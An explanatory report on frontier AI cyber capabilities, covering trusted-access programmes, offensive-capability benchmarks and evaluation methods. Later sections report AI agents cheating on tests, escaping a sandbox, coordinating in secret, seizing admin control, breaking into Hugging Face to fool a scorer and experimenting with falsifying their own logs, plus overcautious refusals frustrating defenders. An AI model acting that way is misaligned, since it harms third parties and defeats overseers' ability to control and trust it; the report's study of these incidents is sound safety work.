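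In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, also modelled on CVSS. It grades a jailbreak by the abilities it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These factors closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, which suggests the industry is converging on what to measure. But the leading AI companies back the Forum, so a rating from one of its members would still need an outside check.

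Developers who agree on the factors can still rate the same jailbreak differently. OpenAI used a fixed benchmark to rate jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra. A jailbreak that did well on that benchmark could count as severe for OpenAI but score zero on Anthropic's scale if an open-weight model did equally well.

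## Giving verified defenders wider access

A model can't verify whether a user has permission to attack a target, so a developer can check users' identities in advance and block fewer requests from those who pass. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use this approach, known as trusted access.

Checking identity doesn't fully replace checking authorisation. A passport and a company registration can show that an applicant is a real penetration tester at a real firm, but not that the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. The developer has to take the tester's word for that, though it knows whom to hold responsible if the tester lied.

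### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began giving verified defenders wider access in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot that gave users more freedom based on their identity and trustworthiness. Teams that needed even more freedom could ask to join an invitation-only group. Members could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malicious software, or test systems destructively or without permission.

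In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted professionals who applied for it. It was the first of four security models OpenAI released that year, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, frustrated researchers by refusing too often. It completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains.

By August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two tiers of access under the name Daybreak, described in its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

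Daybreak Blue removed the filters around general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol but left the models' own refusals in place. It made almost no difference to the most advanced requests, because Sol refuses almost all of them even without the filters. Blue is more useful for work such as malware analysis and incident response, where a filter may block requests the model would have answered.

Daybreak Red gave approved users GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised version of Sol that completes nearly all of these requests. But GPT-5.6-Cyber was not consistently more skilled than Sol. It did better on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, while Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

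OpenAI has since changed which models each tier covers. By late November, OpenAI offered the following:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not needed | Adults, companies and governments | Businesses; individuals can't apply |
| Intended work | Code review, patching, planning defences | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Authorised attacks on systems, controlled vulnerability research |
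| Models that refuse less | None | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | Also GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation and planned work, and give OpenAI information to verify them. They also have to make legal promises about how they will use the models. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with hardware security keys, which are small devices that prevent a thief from logging in with only a stolen password.

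Approval doesn't loosen any safeguards until an administrator enables the wider access and the user turns on Daybreak for a request. Some safeguards remain even under Red. Members may not resell their access or build it into products for customers.

Users need separate approval, on top of Red, for the strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI released it on 5 November and rates it Critical. By default, requests through its programming interface must come from networks OpenAI approved. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for something risky, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026).

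Vetting customers does not stop a model from attacking the wrong system on its own. OpenAI tested for this by giving models a hard task near easy targets that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given the instructions.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's three tiers

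Anthropic started by choosing partners rather than taking applications. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally, to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presents this as a way to fix important software before attackers get similar models.

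In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. The project had roughly 200 partners, at most about a thousandth of that number.

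Claude Mythos 5 replaced the preview model that month. It has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a partner could use it for offensive tests that Fable 5 would block. In August Anthropic extended indirect access to its business customers, who could scan their code with Claude Security, a product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and lists flaws with suggested repairs.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that offering the model through security products is much safer, because users who can't prompt the model can't ask it for an exploit. That is true, but a customer with a copy of someone else's code might still be able to scan it for flaws and learn where to attack. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar effort to bring its models into security companies' products and services.

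On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
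| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access needs stronger evidence, such as a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

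Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Even a power company testing its own grid may not use Claude to break equipment.

Anthropic includes its strongest security model, now Mythos 5.2, in all three of its access tiers, and higher tiers unlock more kinds of work. At OpenAI, higher tiers also unlock stronger models. An independent researcher can therefore use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work with fewer blocks, but generally gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

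### Google's Fairwind programme

Google launched its Fairwind programme in September with more than 650 partners. The programme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). It initially offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model that works with a Google tool for finding and repairing flaws.

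Google checks applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams and must track each employee's use. Partners can simulate attacks with permission and take malicious software apart for defensive or academic research.

At the end of September, Google gave trusted defenders a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, before anyone else and without its cyber guardrails. The general public was to get it later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

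### What defenders have found

The largest published result comes from Project Glasswing. In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about six weeks. Earlier finds included a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years even though automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

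OpenAI's early work with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated all of them high severity. OpenAI also reported exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Johnson reports that the software's owners had patched all of these flaws, while Riley says only that Mozilla had fixed many of the 81.

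Other results are harder to assess. The technology chief of the security company SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed after weeks of occasional effort. Google says Gemini 4 Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

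These are real gains for defenders, but they don't show how much loosening the safeguards contributed. A test of that would compare two similar teams working on the same software, one with trusted access and one with the public model. The developers also found some of the flaws themselves, so those results are better evidence of what the models can do than of what customers have achieved.

Anthropic says progress in fixing software flaws now depends on how quickly people can confirm, report and patch what the models find. Until users have installed a patch, an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw. Giving more people tools for finding flaws could therefore add to the backlog of unpatched flaws unless they also get help with repairs.

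### How attackers could get through the checks

An attacker with an approved account doesn't need a jailbreak to get most of the help that safeguards normally block. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

Attackers could steal an approved user's access. Hardware keys make stolen passwords much less useful, and Anthropic requires its customers to replace access keys at least every seven days. The hacker who used stolen keys for a month would have needed new ones several times under that rule. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing access keys for Defense Access and will require logins that resist phishing. These measures don't help much if an intruder controls a computer where an approved user is already logged in.

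Insiders pass identity checks because they are who they say they are. For its upper two tiers, Anthropic asks organisations to confirm that they run background checks and use devices they control. It also caps the number of users. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing an account or losing control of it, an organisation with 75 users would have about a 7% chance of at least one incident that year, and one with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance.

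Sharing an account would defeat both the identity check and the cap. All three companies forbid members from giving outsiders access, and Google's requirement to track each employee should make sharing easier to spot. Enforcement still depends partly on the member organisation, which may be slow to report its own staff.

False credentials are a risk because attackers already pose as security workers, as the espionage group that used Claude did. Anthropic now prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Such checks should stop a simple lie, but a hostile government could set up a real company and employ qualified testers.

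Some attackers also have real credentials. One of the undergraduates whom Anthropic caught looking for zero-days had interned at a security company. Such a person might pass a background check.

These risks grow with the programme. If 1% of applicants are attackers and the checks stop 95% of them, five attackers would get in from 10,000 applicants and 150 from 300,000. Anthropic's goal of reaching hundreds of thousands of defenders therefore requires either much better checks or tighter limits on what each new member can do.

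### What monitoring adds

Monitoring can catch people whom the initial checks missed. An intruder's actions may look like a tester's, but the developer can compare them with the work the customer described. If a hospital's security team started attacking a bank, the developer would have reason to investigate. Banning a verified customer is also more effective than banning an anonymous one, who can simply open another account with a new email address.

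Anthropic requires programme members to let it keep their data, by default for 30 days for Mythos models, and has people review warnings from its automated systems. It doesn't generally offer the programme through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review. But it lets some organisations with existing exemptions take part without data retention, which makes incidents harder to reconstruct.

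Monitoring also poses a risk to defenders, because their requests may contain secret details of flaws in their own or their clients' systems. In October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some members feared that OpenAI would use their work to train a competitor to their businesses.

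Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run automated safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That could protect secrets better, but human investigators might have less data to examine.

### Who gets left out

Trusted access gives AI companies power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that security firms long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm that gets a strong model months before its rivals may win their customers. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. This helps a little, but OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

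Small organisations have more trouble meeting the requirements. A large bank probably already has managed devices, an annual security audit and a team of certified testers. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm that has none of Anthropic's preferred proofs must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. A skilled tester who works alone can't apply.

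O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that restricted access protects companies that can afford it, while the volunteer open-source maintainers whose code those companies use receive the resulting reports of flaws. A volunteer might get 50 reports in a week and have only one afternoon to deal with them.

Defenders outside the United States face extra uncertainty. In June a US order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, and the shutdown that followed frustrated security customers, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. The US government's role in Specialized Access also lets it influence which foreign infrastructure gets the strongest testing.

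The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them could exclude honest defenders in countries whose hospitals and power grids are also under attack.

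The developers have responded partly by opening their lower tiers to individuals. Open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access, and independent researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue. Prices have also fallen. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview in April.

They have also offered money, mostly as credits for their own models. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in February, and its *Daybreak* now advertises $1 billion for defenders. Anthropic promised up to $100 million for Glasswing and related work, and later $35 million for organisations that help secure open-source software. Credits pay for scans and draft patches, but maintainers can't use them to pay someone to review the patches.

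Cash is therefore more useful for the backlog, but the companies have given much less of it. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations in April. Google has put $36 million into 35 American clinics that give free, hands-on security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and utilities. That is less than $29,000 for each organisation. The clinics can help organisations that have no security team and would struggle to use a powerful model even if a developer approved them.

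Restricting access also gives defenders only limited time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or as early as December 2026. It warned that these companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. Once such a model appears, maintainers who have not yet received help will have to fix their software while attackers use the model to search for flaws.

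## Measuring offensive ability with the safeguards off

How strict a model's safeguards need to be and which defenders should get a looser version depend on what the model can do without safeguards. Evaluators can't learn this from the public version, because a refusal looks like a failure even if the model could have done the task.

One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how large the error can be. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% on a set of 60 questions that are hard to answer without laboratory experience. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raises the score to 83.8%, which is above OpenAI's warning level of 80% for this test. The true figure is probably in between, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

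Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse gives a better measure of its offensive ability. Switching off the classifiers isn't enough, because the model's trained refusals remain. OpenAI gave some outside testers both the normal GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which apparently refuses less. One of those testers was METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own.

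Results from an unprotected model are a good guide to what a skilled jailbreaker could do, because the best universal jailbreaks leave almost all of a model's ability intact. The results also apply to theft, since someone who stole a model's parameters could get around its safeguards in the same way as someone who downloads an open-weight model.

### Exercises, benchmarks and simulated networks

The simplest tests are single exercises, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text. The score is the share of exercises it solves. These tests are easy to run and mark, but they quickly become too easy for new models. OpenAI built its current set from 63 puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, could rarely solve. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 96.7% on them.

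Benchmarks of known vulnerabilities use real flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. The model gets the unfixed version and has to turn the flaw into a working exploit. Two of the benchmarks OpenAI uses score this very differently:

- **ExploitBench** awards partial credit. It divides the path to a full exploit into 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code on the target. The model gets five tries at each of 41 flaws, and an ability counts if the model shows it in any of them.
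- **ExploitGym** awards none. The model has two or six hours to turn each of 869 flaws into a complete exploit, and a second AI system checks that it used the intended flaw.

Scoring a model on its best of five tries overstates how often an exploit would work the first time. A model with a 30% chance of showing an ability on each try would show it at least once in five tries 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark is also no longer useful for comparing the strongest models.

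Cyber ranges are simulated networks used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. AISI reports both how many steps the model completes and how many attempts reach the end. A model that stops at step 31 of 32 has shown most of the necessary skill, but its attack still fails.

### Testing models on real products

A model may reproduce solutions to known flaws from its training data, so Irregular, an AI security company, built a benchmark of real, mostly up-to-date products to test whether models can find new flaws.

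In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the model gets a real phone, database or network with its normal defences, and a fixed goal such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. It verifies success using hidden text that the model can read only after reaching the goal.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. On some phones it installs an app with a unique name that the browser should not be able to detect. If the model outputs that name while working through the browser, it has probably got past a barrier, even if it never reaches the goal.

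Since nobody knows beforehand how to solve the challenges, Irregular has to predict how hard each one will be. It sorts them into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, but the predictions are rough. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and only 30% of the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The total across all the challenges is therefore more reliable than the result for any one level.

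The benchmark also changes as companies update their products. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) when Irregular first tested it, and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later comparison with Astra, which solved 86. Changes to the benchmark probably explain much of Sol's improvement. Irregular therefore advises comparing models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

### The results for GPT-5.6 Sol

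GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because Irregular and AISI both tested it, and both compared it with GPT-5.5:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level single exercises (AISI) | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| Atomic Challenges, 22 short tasks (Irregular) | All 22 solved at least once | All 22 solved at least once |
| CyScenarioBench, 11 long attack scenarios (Irregular) | About 25% average success | 28% average success; 7 of 11 solved at least once |
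| FrontierCyber, real products (Irregular) | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |
| The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack (AISI) | Completed in 2 of 10 attempts | Completed in 7 of 10 attempts |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the model was slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. It could do very difficult individual tasks but was unreliable at carrying out whole operations by itself. It solved 7 of the 11 long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across attempts was 28%.

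The results from AISI's simulated network suggest a larger improvement, but ten attempts per model are too few to measure it well. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the observed seven successes to two would occur by chance about 7% of the time. AISI's margins of error on the individual exercises also overlap. The evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable is that it did better on most of the tests, though no single test is convincing alone.

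The software around a model, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. It lets the model run commands, records what the model has tried and controls when it stops. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network, until a cheap harness closed the gap between the models. Testing with a poor harness could therefore make weaker models look much safer than they are.

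### AISI's hardest simulated network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol was completing it most of the time, so AISI needed a harder test.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on its hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, but the main difference is that AISI did not deliberately include a way to break through. The models had to find their own way to administrative control of the research department's Windows machines.

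GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least about 78%.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

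Evaluators can easily miss such abilities if they stop a test too early. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the same limit would have stopped it after about 3% of them.

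### What the results do not show about defended networks

Zero Energy had strong security settings and ran automated protection software on its machines, but it had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and shut the intruder out.

A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They were supposed to break into the machines exposed to the outside first, but they could reach protected internal services directly. AISI had also turned off one group of Windows protections, which didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

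All of this made the attack easier. But the network was also small and tidy. It had no real employees whom an attacker could trick into giving up a password, and no forgotten equipment, such as a server that nobody had updated for years. Zero Energy also didn't include cloud services, which most organisations rely on. A real network could therefore be easier or harder to break into than AISI's.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, although it was much better at nearly everything else. Astra succeeded 52% of the time on short evasion tasks, compared with 51% for Sol. If this pattern also holds on large networks, a security team that watches for intruders and responds quickly should still catch many AI attacks.

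Among these results, only Alias Robotics, a security company, tested active defence. When it added AI defenders to simulated networks that attackers had always taken over, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55%. The company promotes its own security AI, so it has an interest in this result. The wide range suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the network and the defender.

The defenders also have to be fast. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra that began at 6pm on a Friday would finish before 9:30 on Saturday morning. A company that checks its alarms only on weekdays wouldn't find out until Monday, two days later.

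AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled person could redirect a model when it got stuck, so the tests may understate what a criminal group could do with it. Constantin reports that the NCSC responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### From test results to risk levels

OpenAI uses its capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, to help decide whether a model reaches the High risk level. To rule out the Critical level, it has the model spend several days searching widely used, well-protected software for new flaws and trying to exploit them.

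GPT-5.6 Sol did well enough on the first two to count as High. In the long search it gained limited control over some target programs but never produced a complete exploit, which OpenAI took as evidence against a Critical rating. It was weakest at judging which leads deserved more work.

OpenAI applied the same conclusion to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna because they had done worse on simpler tests. This is reasonable if models that are worse at short puzzles are also worse at long searches, which is probably true within the same model family.

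A model that breaks into a system during a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better harness or more time. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests set only a lower bound on what a model can do. With GPT-6 Astra, the company sensibly began preparing for a Critical rating without waiting for proof.

OpenAI made the model refuse more and improved its safeguards' ability to connect activity across separate conversations. This ability matters more for a model that can work on an attack for days.

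Outside test results can arrive too late to affect a release. AISI published its Zero Energy report three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI may have shared its findings with OpenAI earlier, but the public did not have them when either model was released.

Developers can also influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had given METR sensitive information. Such a review can protect that information, but readers can't tell whether it also softened criticism.

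### What evaluators do with new vulnerabilities

GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in real products during Irregular's evaluation. One let a user with read-only access to a popular database take over far more of the system. Irregular thinks an experienced specialist would normally need several days to find and exploit that flaw. Another let a malicious phone app read, change or delete other apps' files, even on phones with the latest updates.

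Irregular reported all the flaws privately to the companies or maintainers responsible. Its public account describes what an attacker could do with each flaw but leaves out product names and technical details, because some users might still be running vulnerable versions. Irregular did the same for the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found in September.

This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaws were or whether the model found them without help. Evaluators could publish the details once most users have installed the fixes, which would let others check the claims with little extra risk.

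But they should not publish as soon as a maker has written a fix, as another of Irregular's tests shows. The maintainers of a program had added a security fix to its public code 55 minutes before the test began. GPT-5.6 Sol found the fix and, five hours after it appeared, had a working attack on the version people were still using. The maintainers did not release an updated version until four days later. An attacker with the same model would have had nearly four days before users could install the official update.

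Delaying a private report is also dangerous if someone else can find the same flaw. GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so other people using the older model might have found them too. Private reports therefore have to go out quickly, even if publication comes later.

### Faulty tests and AI judges

The governments that run these tests are still working out how to do them well. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an exercise by official bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. AISI led the cybersecurity part, and Singapore's institute led a part on fraud and leaks of private information. The participants were more interested in how to test AI agents than in how the models scored.

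In the tests on fraud and leaks, the agents used tools that only simulated actions such as sending money. This kept the tests from affecting outsiders but made the tests less realistic. Some existing tests used a language model to imitate tools, but its responses varied from run to run. The teams instead wrote their tools by hand so that every agent faced the same conditions.

Seah and colleagues also had people check the verdicts of two AI judges. If a technical fault made a result impossible to assess, they recorded it separately rather than as a pass or a failure. In the cybersecurity part, the teams analysed the effects of rewording the instructions and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers the tests ran on.

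Small faults like these can change a headline result. GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy is 11 out of 11 if AISI excludes the run that the infrastructure problem stopped, and 11 out of 12 (92%) if it counts that run as a failure. Excluding the run is fair because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but evaluators should say when they exclude runs, as AISI did by referring to "completed" runs.

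### How often models cheat

A model can also get a good score without doing the work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, although nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

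| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, probing the testing software for answers and attacking computers that were not part of the test. The true rates of cheating may be higher, because the AI monitor AISI used could have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests to AISI that training methods have a large influence on cheating.

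These figures count attempts, most of which may achieve nothing. A similar review by CAISI, which NIST described in 2025, found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most benchmarks. But CAISI did find GPT-5 looking up published answers to hacking puzzles. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server using a particular flaw but overloaded it with data instead. The automatic grader counted the task as solved because the server was down. ExploitGym's check for the intended flaw guards against this kind of mistake.

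The way evaluators count cheating can change a score considerably. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs but cheats in 12 of those 50. Its score is 50% if the evaluator accepts every success, 38% if cheating counts as failure, and 43% if the evaluator discards the 12 cheating runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on METR's software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

Counting every shortcut as a failure could also hide a real danger. Although copying an answer from the internet doesn't show that a model can hack, breaking into a computer that the rules put off limits does, and a criminal would have no reason to follow those rules. Evaluators who want to know how dangerous a model is should therefore report these break-ins separately instead of just subtracting them from the score.

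Models did not reliably report cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning isn't dependable evidence either. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of cheating in 40% of the cases in which it cheated.

AISI also has people review the records of its published tests, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. But AISI warns that pressure to test new models quickly may leave too little time for this review. Cutting off internet access would prevent models from looking up answers, but some tasks require them to download software.

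## When tests reached real systems, and how to contain them

Models sometimes cheat on hacking tests by hacking systems outside the test. In the summer of 2026, models being tested broke into or interfered with systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests. OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic have each published accounts of what happened in their own tests.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The tests ran without the public product's classifiers, in a sandbox meant to keep the models off the internet. Copies of the models, each working as an agent on its own task, escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

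OpenAI traces the trouble back to May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service that supplied them with software. By the end of the month, some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw part of this. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity knocked the service offline on 4 July, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. When testing resumed on 7 July, the incident-response leaders did not yet know that the agents were communicating.

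By 8 July agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 server components in Hugging Face's live systems, took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also misused an account and an application that belonged to customers of two other companies. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face's responders cut off the intruders on 13 July without help from commercial models, which had refused their requests. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to the tests. On 20 July it found stolen keys that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and on 21 July it publicly took responsibility. By then agents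 had also gained extensive control over part of OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

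According to OpenAI, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. According to METR, they did it mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

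Guarding the answers more closely would therefore not have prevented the attack. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

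The instructions do not explain the behaviour, because they made clear that agents could use only the intended flaw. METR found agents joining the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

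METR's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. The reviewers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. They found that it made errors and relied too readily on the agents' own view of events.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI's incident happened in the same month but was not an escape. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and none tried to break out of the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems.

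AISI compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

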